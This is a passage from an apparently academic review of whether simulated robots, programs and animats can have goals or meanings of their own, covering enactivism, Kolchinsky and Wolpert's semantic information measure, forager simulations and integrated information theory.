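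The part of this argument that rests on where the robot's goals came from is weak, for the reason Dennett gave with his robot that protects a sleeper. People did not choose to feel thirst either. A better reason to distinguish animals from the robot is that an animal's thirst depends on the state of the processes that keep it alive. By contrast, if Parisi's two inputs stayed at their maximum for a year, his robot would be in no worse condition.

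The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had drawn a pessimistic conclusion from similar considerations. He thought that things could be significant for a program only if it included a detailed model of a body and motivations very like ours, and that nobody would ever manage to write one. Froese and Ziemke answer that copying a human body would not explain why having a body makes things significant. They propose to find out what does this in even the simplest organisms and to build the simplest agent that has it. They arrive at two requirements:

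- **Constitutive autonomy.** The agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct system, instead of being a thing that its designer has assembled and marked off from its surroundings.
- **Adaptivity.** The agent must also be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense.

An agent does not meet these requirements if a designer writes its goals into it. Froese and Ziemke suggest that designers instead create environments in which self-maintaining agents could emerge. The agents' concerns would then follow from what they need to survive.

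### Robots that keep their neurons within bounds

Experiments with simulated robots had already tried out part of this programme. They build on the ideas of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that an animal's behaviour is adaptive if it keeps certain essential variables, such as the oxygen in its blood, within survivable limits. When a variable leaves those limits, something in the animal keeps changing until the variable returns. The psychologist James Taylor used Ashby's theory to explain how people who wear distorting spectacles gradually learn to act normally again.

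Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, built simulated robots that could go through something similar. Their essential variables were the activity levels of their artificial neurons. When a neuron's activity left a set range, the connections around it began to change. Di Paolo evolved the robots to approach a series of lights while keeping their neurons in range, then swapped their left and right light sensors. The swap disrupted their approach to the lights and pushed neurons out of range. With enough time, robots could recover, although they had never been exposed to swapped sensors during evolution.

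In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese made the swap intermittent. Their robot was a disc with two light sensors, two motors and three neurons. Each neuron's connections changed only when the neuron was outside its range of −2 to 2. The robot ran for 15,000 simulated seconds, and its sensors swapped sides every 250 seconds. Artificial evolution set 36 of the robot's parameters.

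The researchers then ran the best robot 10,000 times. After the first swap it turned in circles and hardly approached the light until its sensors swapped back. Its performance with swapped sensors improved over the first 10,000 seconds or so. By the end it reached the light either way and could switch between normal and swapped vision without its neurons going out of range. The neural activity that guided it under normal vision had also changed, even though it had always been able to reach the light with normal vision.

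Nothing in Di Paolo's robots represents the sensor swap or specifies a response to it. The swap disturbs the robots' own activity, which changes until the disturbance ends. This is closer to adaptivity than an input called "thirst" is. But if the robots care about light, they do so only because of the score that governed their evolution. A robot could equally have settled its neurons by sitting in the dark, but evolution removed such robots. The scoring in the later experiment was more specific still. Santos and colleagues rewarded robots for *failing* with swapped sensors in the first half of their lives and succeeding in the second half, so they selected partly for recovery.

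The robots also do not produce themselves. If a neuron stays out of range, its connections keep changing, but the neuron doesn't decay and the robot doesn't fall apart. The experimenters chose that range, whereas an animal's limits are the points at which it breaks down.

### A program that works out its own goals

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (2015) that a program can have meanings of its own without producing itself. They say something has first-person meaning for a system if it bears on the system's goals and the system recognises this. The meaning is "cold" if the system only has this information, and "phenomenal" if it also feels something. They claim only cold meanings for their program, and think meanings comparable with ours would require feeling.

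They argue that the enactivists' complaint about robots applies to organisms too. A bacterium follows rules just as a program does, they say, because physical forces and its present state determine everything it does. The idea that sugar is good for the bacterium is therefore in the observer's head too. An organism also does not make everything about itself, since it did not make the electrical forces that drive its chemistry. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether a system really has goals, as long as it comes to see itself as having them.

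Their program has a part that acts and a part that watches. The acting part stacks three blocks on a table with four spaces, so that A is on B and B is on C. It follows instructions and has no representation of a goal. The watching part receives a record of each arrangement and each move, but starts with no information about goals or what moves do. The researchers ran the acting part from 120 starting positions. The watching part then identified facts that were true at the end of every run but not throughout, and listed them as goals: A is on B, B is on C, and nothing is on A. It also determined what each move requires and changes, and that B must be on C before A goes on B. It could explain individual moves, such as taking A off B and putting it on the table to clear B for the next move. When the researchers gave the goals and the descriptions of moves to a planning program, it found better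 ways to stack the blocks than the acting part had used.

The researchers concede that "nothing is on A" may not be a real goal, since it is true whenever the stack is complete. The assumption that every run ends in success causes a deeper problem. If the program controlled a robot whose battery was always flat by the end of a run, the watching part would add a flat battery to its list of goals. It could never detect this mistake, because nothing goes better or worse for the program whatever the list contains. The watching part interprets the acting part much as an outside observer would, and putting the observer inside the machine doesn't make the goals matter to the machine.

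Requiring a system to recognise its own goals also seems too strict. Botelho and colleagues cite research suggesting that infants do not understand other people as having goals until they are about nine months old. If infants also do not recognise their own goals before that age, then hunger has no first-person meaning for a newborn under this definition.

Still, the comparison with bacteria is a serious challenge. As Botelho and colleagues note, Thompson and Froese accept that a simple organism's sense-making is not the first-person perspective of a conscious being. Without consciousness, the bacterium's standpoint has to consist entirely in how it maintains and regulates itself, so a program with the same organisation should have a standpoint too.

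### Whether an energy variable is a need

Suppose the programmer gives the grid-world fox a number called "energy", which starts at 20, falls by one each turn and rises by ten with each catch. The simulation deletes the fox when the number reaches zero. The programmer also makes the fox hunt only while the number is below 12. The child watching the screen will now say that the fox hunts because it is hungry.

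The role of the number labelled "energy" matters more than its label. Animals would need glucose just as much if chemists renamed it, so the objection that "energy" is just a label, as "fox" is, proves very little.

One line of code in this program uses the fox's energy number to determine whether the fox hunts, and another deletes the fox when the number reaches zero. If the programmer removes the second line, the number will fall to −500 and the fox will keep hunting as well as before. The computer runs the fox's routine in the same way whether the number is 19 or 1, so the fox's energy doesn't power anything. Removing one rule couldn't stop a real fox from starving, because food supplies the material and energy for the processes that make up the fox. The number in the program is a countdown to deletion that catches happen to postpone, so it isn't literally a need.

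Botelho and colleagues could reply that the deletion rule is a law of the fox's world, and that real foxes did not choose the laws of their world either. That is true, but no law of physics is specifically about foxes. A real fox starves under the same laws that govern stones, because its parts depend on one another and the supply that keeps them going has run out. The grid world needs a special rule to delete its fox because that fox has no parts that could fail in this way.

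The objection therefore applies to this fox, not to software in general. The Game of Life has no rule specifically for gliders. The cells that make up a glider at one tick produce the glider at the next, and if it runs into an eater, the rule that sustained it also destroys it. A glider is arguably a crude self-producing system, although it is not adaptive, since it never turns aside. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model that more closely resembled a cell. A catalyst turns loose particles into links, the links join into a chain around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. If someone added a way for the chain to move towards loose particles when links ran short, a shortage of particles would affect the chain much as starvation affects an animal.

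Someone who follows Searle will say that this would be a simulated need, which is no more a need than a simulated rainstorm is wet. An enactivist can object more specifically that links decay in the model only because a programmer wrote a rule for decay. Without that rule, the computer's memory would preserve them without any upkeep, whereas real cells break down unless they maintain themselves, and nobody has to arrange this. The difference is real, but it concerns the source of the decay. Once the rule is in place, the chain has to keep repairing itself or it will disappear.

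A physical robot's motors stop when its battery runs down, so its charge is more than a label. But its frame and circuits stay intact, and it works again once someone recharges it. Jonas would say this shows that the robot had nothing at stake, but being able to stop and restart doesn't rule out having needs. Tardigrades, animals around half a millimetre long, can dry out, stop almost all metabolism and revive years later. The more important difference is that a tardigrade made its own body and must resume repairing it once wet, while the robot neither made nor repairs its own.

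People also care about many things that do nothing to keep them alive, and some of these, such as smoking, make death more likely. Enactivists have responded by looking for self-maintenance in behaviour as well as in metabolism. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines one kind of autonomy as keeping essential variables within bounds through behaviour, and treats this as separate from the processes that build the body. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits might themselves be self-maintaining systems. A habit such as an evening walk grows stronger each time someone follows it and fades if they stop.

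Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply a similar idea to a well-known mistake that infants make. An infant who has found a toy at place A several times will often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy at place B. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict among the infant's own goals and ways of acting. On this account, the infant fails by its own standard, and we can identify the failure without consulting its evolutionary history.

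These proposals fit human concerns much better than survival does, but they make it harder to exclude machines. A program that never metabolises could have patterns of behaviour that sustain one another and weaken with disuse. If that is enough for things to matter to a system, the fox might have had concerns of its own without any energy variable. If metabolism is also necessary, enactivists must explain how losing a game of chess can matter to a player whose survival never depended on it.

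## Measuring meaning by what a system needs to know to persist

The enactivists' theory provides no method for working out which of a self-maintaining system's internal states matter to it, or how much. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to calculate both. They count information about the environment as meaningful for a system if it affects whether the system continues to exist.

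They want a definition that applies to any physical system and depends only on how the system and its surroundings behave. They reject definitions that depend on a goal someone else assigned, as when an economist measures how much a forecast raises a trader's profit. They also reject teleosemantics, because it defines meaning by a system's history and does not cover systems that no selection process produced, such as protocells. On their theory, Swampman's memory of where to find water could have meaning from the moment he appears.

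### Scrambling what an agent knows

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how strongly two things correlate, but not what the correlation means. The mutual information between two things is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this correlation syntactic information, and they call the part of it that affects a system's persistence semantic information.

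An invented example shows how they separate the two. A simulated agent lives near four burrows. A predator is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent would die if it entered the predator's burrow. A nearby wall is equally likely to be red or green, and its colour affects nothing. The agent's memory correctly records the predator's burrow (2 bits) and the wall's colour (1 bit). At nightfall the agent picks one of the other three burrows at random and sleeps there.

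Suppose a researcher runs this world many times, but first scrambles some or all of the match between the agent's memory and the world. She can scramble just the colour by replacing the colour in each memory with a random one, or scramble everything by giving each agent an entirely random memory. Viability here is the chance that the agent is alive the next morning.

| What the researcher scrambles | Bits left | Viability |
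| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 100% |
| The wall's colour | 2 | 100% |
| The colour, and whether the predator is in burrow 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Everything | 0 | 75% |

In the third case, the predator is in burrow 1 or 2 half the time. When it is, the agent's memory is wrong half the time, and an agent with a wrong memory picks the predator's burrow one time in three, so one agent in twelve dies. Merging any other pair of burrows would kill the same fraction. Only the colour can be removed without reducing survival, so 2 of the 3 bits are semantic, and the agent's semantic efficiency is 2/3.

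The result depends on how the agent uses its memory as well as on what the memory records. Suppose the agent always sleeps in the next burrow along from the predator's, going from 4 back to 1. It now survives even if its memory doesn't distinguish burrow 1 from burrow 3, because it will sleep in 2 or 4 while the predator is in 1 or 3. The same goes for burrows 2 and 4. The memory is unchanged, but only 1 of its 3 bits is now semantic.

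### The definitions

The general procedure starts by dividing the world into a system X and an environment Y and choosing a time τ at which to check on the system. The researcher also specifies how likely each combination of system and environment is at the start. The mutual information at that point is

I(X₀; Y₀) = Σ p(x₀, y₀) log₂ [ p(x₀, y₀) / (p(x₀) p(y₀)) ]

The sum runs over all the combinations, and it is zero if the system's state is independent of the environment's. System and environment then run until time τ, when the researcher calculates the system's viability, V. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe this as its "degree of existence", and they usually define it as negative entropy:

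V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

Entropy, S, measures how widely probability is spread over possible states. It is zero if the system is certain to be in one state and 3 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of eight states.

To scramble some of the information, the researcher sorts the environment's states into groups. The system keeps its information about which group the environment is in, but loses any information about which member of the group it is. Putting every state in one group scrambles everything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then define four quantities:

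- **Value of information** is the viability of the actual system minus its viability when everything is scrambled. It can be negative.
- **The amount of semantic information** is the mutual information that remains under the optimal intervention, which is the scrambling that removes as much information as possible while leaving viability unchanged.
- **Semantic efficiency** is the amount of semantic information divided by the original mutual information. It lies between 0 and 1.
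- **The semantic content** of a system's state x₀ is the probability p(y₀ | x₀) of each state of the environment, given x₀, under the optimal intervention.

If the first agent's memory reads "burrow 3, red", its semantic content is that the predator is certainly in burrow 3 and that the wall is as likely to be green as red. There may also be more than one optimal intervention. If a system has records of two equally good food sources but time to reach only one, scrambling either record does not harm it, but scrambling both might be fatal. Each optimal intervention then gives the system's states a different content, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

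Negative entropy may seem an odd measure of existence. The reasoning is that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms would be alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones. If A is the set of living states, they show that

p(alive) ≲ (log₂|X| − S) / (log₂|X| − log₂|A|)

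For the bacterium, the denominator of this fraction is 46 million bits. If its entropy is only 23 million bits below the maximum, it has at most about an even chance of being alive. So an organism must keep its entropy low to survive. But a thing can have low entropy without being alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that the measure would not register a change from a human to a rhinoceros, since both have low entropy.

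### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Viability alone is not enough for meaning. A rock, for example, keeps its entropy low for a very long time without needing any information about its surroundings. If someone swapped rocks between fields, so that each rock's state had nothing to do with its new surroundings, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year.

A hurricane is more like an organism, because it lasts only while energy flows through it from warm ocean to cold air. But a hurricane moved to another place with a warm ocean and cool air would be about as viable an hour later as if it had stayed put, so it doesn't need to be correlated with the details of a particular ocean.

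Some birds hide food around a forest and remember where. If someone moved them to random forests, they would search in the wrong places, and more of them would die within the year, so their memories have a high value of information. The same test separates these birds from the candle flame, which, like the hurricane, presumably has little or no information whose loss would end it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of the five, and the agent's memory records the food's location, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent moves towards the remembered location and eats if it comes within one step of the food. If it hasn't eaten by the fifth turn, it dies. The agent starts within one step of the three middle locations, so it doesn't need to know which of them the food is in. The optimal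 intervention merges those three and leaves 1.37 bits, for an efficiency of about 0.6.

Scrambling the whole memory lowers viability by 22.1 bits. That figure depends heavily on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's choice to give the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, on the grounds that there are many more ways of being dead than alive. With a random memory, the agent starves in 24% of cases, because the food is at one of the ends two times in five and, when it is, the agent fails to reach it three times in five. Most of the 22.1 bits comes from that 24% chance of gaining 100 bits of entropy.

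They divide this value by the 2.32 bits of mutual information and get about 9.5, which they call the thermodynamic multiplier. It compares the benefit of information with the minimum energy physically required to acquire it. At room temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. In their example, one bit specifies which of two places contains a hamburger that provides a million joules. Without that bit, a system with time to check only one place would get half a million fewer joules on average.

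### Information from the senses

The bird already has its information when the year begins. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this stored semantic information. A bacterium swimming towards food mostly relies on new information, which it collects as it goes, and they call the useful part of this observed semantic information. To measure it, they replace mutual information with transfer entropy:

T(Y_t → X_{t+1}) = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

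Researchers measure how much knowing the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. They add this up over all the time steps, then rerun the system while scrambling what the environment passes to it at each step. They leave the starting conditions and the system's effects on its environment unchanged.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried this on a simulated forager. It starts with half a tank of fuel, burns it while travelling at constant speed across a square 100 units wide, and dies when the tank is empty. The square starts with 1,000 pieces of food, which decay and reappear at random. The forager collects any food within one unit of its path and can detect food up to four units away. When it detects some, it turns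 towards it and keeps going straight until it collects something.

The researchers defined viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the direction its sensor gave, and ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors made almost no difference to lifetimes, but past a certain point, which the researchers call the semantic threshold, lifetimes fell sharply.

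The threshold follows from geometry. If the food is four units away and the forager can collect anything within one unit of its path, it will get the food as long as it is no more than about 14.5 degrees off course. A sensor with errors up to that size provides log₂ π − log₂ sin⁻¹(1/4), or about 3.6 bits, each time it detects food. Greater precision is nearly useless, and each bit makes the most difference near the threshold.

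Runs with sensors above the threshold averaged about 750 time steps, as long as 15 full tanks would last without food. At the same speed, the researchers' formula predicts that a forager whose sensor gives random directions would survive only 0.83 times as long as one full tank lasts. The threshold did not change when the researchers varied the forager's speed, used the median lifetime instead of the average, or had the forager search by wandering at random.

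However, small errors did do some harm, because a forager slightly off course travels slightly further. The 2018 definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so, strictly speaking, even the precision that saves a tiny detour is meaningful. To get a threshold, researchers have to decide how much loss of viability to ignore. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which describes simulations of a bacterium that follows chemical signals, makes this choice explicit. It defines semantic information as the least transfer entropy needed to reach a chosen percentage of the highest possible viability. Viability rose roughly in proportion to the information the bacterium received where nutrients were scarcest, but levelled off where they were more plentiful, so much of the information there made little difference.

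The scrambling is essential because a system may survive well and have a lot of information without surviving because of that information. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) reports a similar plateau and sharp drop in viability for a simulated biosphere, but does not claim a strict semantic threshold because the researchers had not done a full counterfactual analysis. Such an analysis takes a lot of computing even for simple agents. A single set of parameters for the forager took about 8,000 core-hours, although Sowinski and colleagues had simplified the method by tracking only the forager's direction and the nearest food. They warn that the full version may be intractable for realistic systems.

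### How much the researcher decides

Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to find meaning "for the system itself", yet they say the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". But in later papers that Kolchinsky co-wrote, Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, say it emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment.

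The 2018 paper gives three reasons to choose a viability function rather than assign a goal. Viability applies to every physical system, whereas goals are usually specific to a situation. Almost any goal requires the system to continue existing. And it may eventually be possible to derive viability from the system's dynamics, for example by finding the states that it settles into and cannot leave. Such a derivation would make viability intrinsic, but it is only a hope, and the first two reasons would also apply to a measure that scientists chose for convenience.

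For simulated agents, a lot depends on this choice. Living rabbits in the grid world can be on many different squares, but all deleted rabbits are in the same state. If someone calculated entropy from the program's variables, scrambling that got every rabbit caught would lower the entropy and so raise the rabbits' viability. The researcher could assign the deleted state a large entropy, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert did for their dead agent, but this would be a stipulation, whereas a dead animal's entropy reflects what happens to its atoms. She could use expected lifetime instead, but someone must then decide that deletion is the end of the rabbit. The forager has the same problem, because its death is just a fuel variable reaching zero. The measure works equally well whether that variable is a real need or a countdown that the programmer added, so it can't settle the enactivists' dispute about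 which of these an artificial agent has.

The other choices also affect the result:

- **The timescale.** Over one minute, the bird's memories of its food make no difference to its survival. Over two hundred years they make no difference either, because the bird will be dead anyway. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales between a tenth of a second and a hundred years.
- **The starting probabilities.** If the predator is always in burrow 3, there is no uncertainty for the agent's memory to reduce. The mutual information is zero, so none of it is semantic, even though the agent would die if its memory named another burrow.
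- **The boundary.** An artificial pancreas measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the device is part of the environment, its measurements are information that the environment has about the person. If it is part of the system, they are internal.

Once a researcher has made the choices, the dynamics determine the results, so the results aren't arbitrary. Dennett similarly thinks that an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance but not how well it will work. But for meaning to belong to the system, something about the system has to favour one set of choices.

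Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that maximise semantic information. A researcher could then search a physical world for agents without deciding in advance where they are. A system would count as an agent to the degree that it has high semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether to maximise the amount of semantic information, its value or the thermodynamic multiplier, and these three measures could identify different agents.

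The proposal can also change what a state means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a second agent that knows where the food is and moves away from it. Its memory has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information as the first agent's, but that information has a value of −13.7 bits. To make its memory most valuable, we should choose starting probabilities under which the memory reads "location 1" when the food is at location 5, because moving away from 1 takes the agent to 5. The state that recorded food at location 1 would then mean that there is food at location 5. This may be the right interpretation of an agent that behaves this way, but the agent has never been in an environment where its memory and the food were related like this.

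LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, are more cautious. They treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the observer's description, and suggest that future work test whether results hold for other plausible boundaries. They prove that a controller needs information to succeed at a simple task if the challenges are unpredictable and call for different responses, and no other causal route to the output exists. But they construct controllers that, like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's two agents, have identical information profiles and opposite results. They conclude that causal information is necessary for this kind of regulation but does not by itself measure agency.

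### Mistakes, and information that makes no difference

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their theory allows for misrepresentation, because information has negative value when a system uses it in a way that harms its survival. But the agent that avoids food has a perfectly accurate memory and uses it badly. This is a practical failure, which Burge distinguished from inaccuracy.

Inaccuracy is harder for the theory to explain. Suppose the burrow agent's memory is wrong one time in ten. When it reads "burrow 3", there is a 90% chance that the predator is in burrow 3 and a 10% chance that it is in some other burrow. If all of this information affects survival, the memory's semantic content is exactly that set of probabilities. The memory therefore isn't false on a night when the predator is in burrow 2, because its content allowed for that. Simple causal theories of content had the same problem. A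 defender could say that the content is whatever is most probable, but in Millikan's beaver example, a splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

The theory also implies that the agent's record of the wall's colour means nothing to it. That is reasonable if "means" refers to what matters to the agent. But if someone repainted the wall, the record would be wrong, and it can be wrong only if it has content. On this account, a state can also guide what an agent does without having any meaning. The five-location agent goes to whichever middle location is recorded in its memory, even though the theory counts the difference between those locations as meaningless.

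Sowinski and colleagues found that a forager approaches immortality as its speed nears a certain limit, even if its sensor gives random directions, because it runs into enough food by accident. Beyond that limit, information about food would no longer affect its survival, so the sensor's signals would lose their meaning even if the forager kept the same sensor and still turned towards food in the same way.

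Under the theory, information can also count as meaningful for the wrong reason. A smoker's knowledge of where to buy cigarettes affects how long she lives, so it may count as semantic information over fifty years, though probably not over an hour. But it counts because smoking could kill her, not because she wants to smoke.

One response is to broaden what counts as viability. Bartlett and colleagues list growth and replication as intrinsic goals alongside staying alive, and they treat information that helps a population grow as a special kind of semantic information. This covers more of what organisms do, but still not a chess player's wish to win. Someone could add winning at chess to the definition, and the calculation would still work. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the framework to drug delivery. It defines viability as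 the probability that the system is in a certain set of states, which someone has to specify. Used this way, the theory measures how much information helps to achieve a chosen result, but not whether that result matters to the system.

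## The view that meaning depends on a system's causal structure

To use Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, a researcher must choose where an agent ends and its environment begins. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, is meant to find that boundary in the system itself. The theory defines it by sets of parts that constrain one another so closely that any division would lose something. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) applies the theory to goals and meaning. She compares two simulated creatures that do equally well at the same task, and argues that only one of them could have goals of its own.

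### Two brains for one task

The creatures, or "animats", live in a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat at the bottom can move one square sideways per step. It scores by catching blocks one square wide ("food") and avoiding blocks three squares wide ("danger").

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment behind the essay. The animat is three squares wide and has a sensor at each end that switches on when a block is above it, at any height. Only a wide block can switch on both sensors at once, so one reading can reveal a block's size. Working out which way the block is moving takes at least two readings, so the animat needs some memory.

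An animat's brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Each element is on or off, and a logical rule determines its next state from the states of the elements connected to it. A genome encodes the rules and connections. The researchers started with 100 animats whose brains had no connections, tested each on 128 blocks, and filled the next generation with mutated copies, mostly of the high scorers. They ran 50 such populations for 60,000 generations.

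Thirteen populations produced animats that got every block right. In six of these populations, the hidden elements fed back to one another, while in the other seven, signals passed only forwards, apart from loops connecting a hidden element to itself.

Both kinds of brain would do well on Dennett's test of predictable behaviour, because we can predict the result of every trial by assuming that the animat tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Both also have a history of selection. Albantakis thinks that neither fact makes the goal the animat's own. She wrote the scoring rule herself, and describing the animat's behaviour in terms of goals restates that rule.

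### Why Albantakis rejects correlation

One could look for the goal in what the animat's brain represents. Researchers can measure how much the brain's internal states, M, reveal about chosen features of the environment, E, beyond what its sensors, S, reveal at that moment:

R = H(E : M | S)

A camera scores zero no matter how many pictures it takes, because it only copies what reaches its sensor. Animats with ten hidden elements scored only about 0.6 bits in a similar task, which is too little to record both the size and direction of a block.

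Albantakis would object even if R were high. An investigator has to choose which features of the environment to compare with the brain. The animat can't do this, so she concludes that the correlation is meaningful to the investigator and not to the animat. Her example is a neuron that fires whenever someone sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and nothing in those signals identifies her. Albantakis argues that if the neuron's firing means anything to the brain, the meaning must come from how the brain's parts constrain one another.

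Albantakis's argument assumes that a connection to the world can't give a state meaning unless the system has access to that connection. Searle needed the same assumption against the robot reply. The animat can't inspect the correlation between its hidden elements and the block's direction, but its success depends on it. If someone scrambled the correlation, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do in their simulations, the animat would start to miss. On Millikan's theory, however, this kind of dependence can give a state its content, given the right history, even if the system has no access to the correlation.

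### Cause information, effect information and Φ

Her alternative starts from a single mechanism, M, such as a logic gate, within a system Z. The mechanism's present state, m at time t, limits which states the system could have been in one step earlier and which it could be in one step later. Albantakis measures these limits with two quantities:

ci(M = m_t) = D( p(z_{t−1} | m_t), p(z_{t−1}) )

ei(M = m_t) = D( p(z_{t+1} | m_t), p(z_{t+1}) )

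D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Cause information, ci, compares the distribution of the system's possible past states given the mechanism's present state with the distribution in which all past states are equally likely. Effect information, ei, makes a similar comparison for future states. Treating all past states as equally likely amounts to putting the system into every possible state and seeing what follows, which separates causes from correlations.

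In her replies to readers of her essay, Larissa Albantakis uses the example of an AND gate, which switches on only if both its inputs were on. If the gate is on, only one of the four possible input states could have preceded it, so it provides 2 bits of information about its inputs. If it is off, any of the other three could have, so it provides only about 0.4 bits. For Albantakis, being an AND gate that is on means constraining the past in this way.

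She grants that this is a very thin kind of meaning. Even a mechanism that correlated with apples couldn't mean "apple" by itself, she says, because that meaning depends on other meanings, such as "fruit", "food" and various colours. Meaning would have to come from the system's cause-effect structure, by which she means all its mechanisms and their constraints together.

Integrated information, Φ, determines which mechanisms belong together. In the 2014 experiment, the researchers divided a set of elements into two parts and replaced the signals from one part to the other with noise, leaving the signals in the opposite direction intact. They then measured how much the cause-effect structure changed. Φ is the smallest change that any such division produces, so it is zero if even one division changes nothing. Among overlapping sets of elements, the one with the highest Φ counts as an entity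 with its own border.

If element A affects element B but B doesn't affect A, blocking signals from B to A changes nothing, because there aren't any, so Φ is zero. Every feedforward network can be divided this way, so its Φ is zero regardless of its size or performance. If A and B affect each other, blocking signals in either direction disrupts the system, so Φ is above zero. A loop from an element to itself gives the animat memory but doesn't raise Φ, because a single element can't be divided.

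Sensors receive nothing from the rest of the brain, and motors send nothing back to it, so they can't belong to the entity either. In Albantakis's recurrent example, this leaves just two hidden elements, which she calls a "brain" within the brain. The feedforward animat has no such core, and she describes it as a cascade of switches around which any border would be arbitrary.

### From a border to a perspective

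The experiment shows that evolution can reach the same perfect score with different causal organisations, though the animats that reached it did not all behave identically. Among the perfect animats, Albantakis and colleagues counted 332 patterns of behaviour in those with Φ above zero and 44 in those with Φ of zero. Feedback also became more common when the task required more memory. When animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, all eight populations that scored above 90% had integrated brains. With so few elements available, feedback was probably an efficient way to remember.

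None of this is evidence that an integrated brain has a perspective. That claim comes from IIT, which starts from features of conscious experience, such as its unity, and infers what a physical system must be like to have them. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) say that a conscious entity must exist for itself, which in physical terms requires causal power over itself. They add that real goals must be meaningful to the agent and be reflected in this causal structure. The animats' scores give no reason to stop doubting that two logic gates acting on each other have a point of view.

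The animats' two hidden elements form at most three mechanisms, one for each element and one for the pair. Albantakis suggests that at best these could specify that something is "this way, not that way", or that two things are the same or different. She says that the animats are still a long way from having intrinsic goals, and concedes to one reader that her essay doesn't explain where in the cause-effect structure meaning is found.

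A bigger brain might not close this gap, because a state with content must be able to be wrong. A working AND gate that is on can't be wrong about its inputs. In the fittest animat from the hardest task, two hidden elements are on together whenever it follows a block to the right. Albantakis and colleagues note that an observer could interpret this as "keep going right", but the mechanisms are always about other elements inside the brain. If the block changed direction, the animat might miss it, but nothing in its cause-effect structure would be false. The theory may identify a system for which things could have meaning, but it doesn't yet explain how that system's states could be about blocks.

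### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no experiment could support a theory of this kind. Their target is IIT as a theory of consciousness:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
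3. Experiments that rely on such measurements can't distinguish the two systems.
4. Scientists can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.
5. So no experiment can show that the recurrent system is conscious and the feedforward one is not.

One way to unfold a network is to make a separate copy of its elements for each time step, with each copy passing its state only to the next. Two hidden elements would become 72 over a 36-step trial, but *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward counterparts that have exactly as many states as the original and therefore need no more memory. So even if evolution favours feedback as an economical design, Φ doesn't measure economy.

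IIT's defenders accept that such counterparts are possible. *Consciousness* (2014) calls a feedforward system that reproduced a person's behaviour a "perfect" zombie. Applied to the animats, the theory implies that unfolding the integrated brain would remove whatever meaning it had, although the animat would still catch the same blocks.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the argument would also count against functionalism. Functionalists think that mental states depend on the internal steps between input and output, and tests of behaviour can't reveal those steps either. Anyone who thinks that Block's lookup table lacks intelligence already accepts that two systems can behave identically and still differ in an important way.

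But Block's table is a poor model for an unfolded network. The table seems unintelligent because it doesn't work anything out. A network unfolded copy by copy goes through the same steps as the original in the same order, but uses different elements for each step. Someone can therefore agree with Block about the table and still think that the unfolded network understands whatever the original understood.

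Internal recordings can distinguish networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four units with a feedforward chain that has the same input-output behaviour at the moment of response. Integrated information was 0.28 bits in the first and zero in the second. No number of behavioural trials at that delay could distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This measures the difference that is central to IIT, but it doesn't show that the difference matters to either network.

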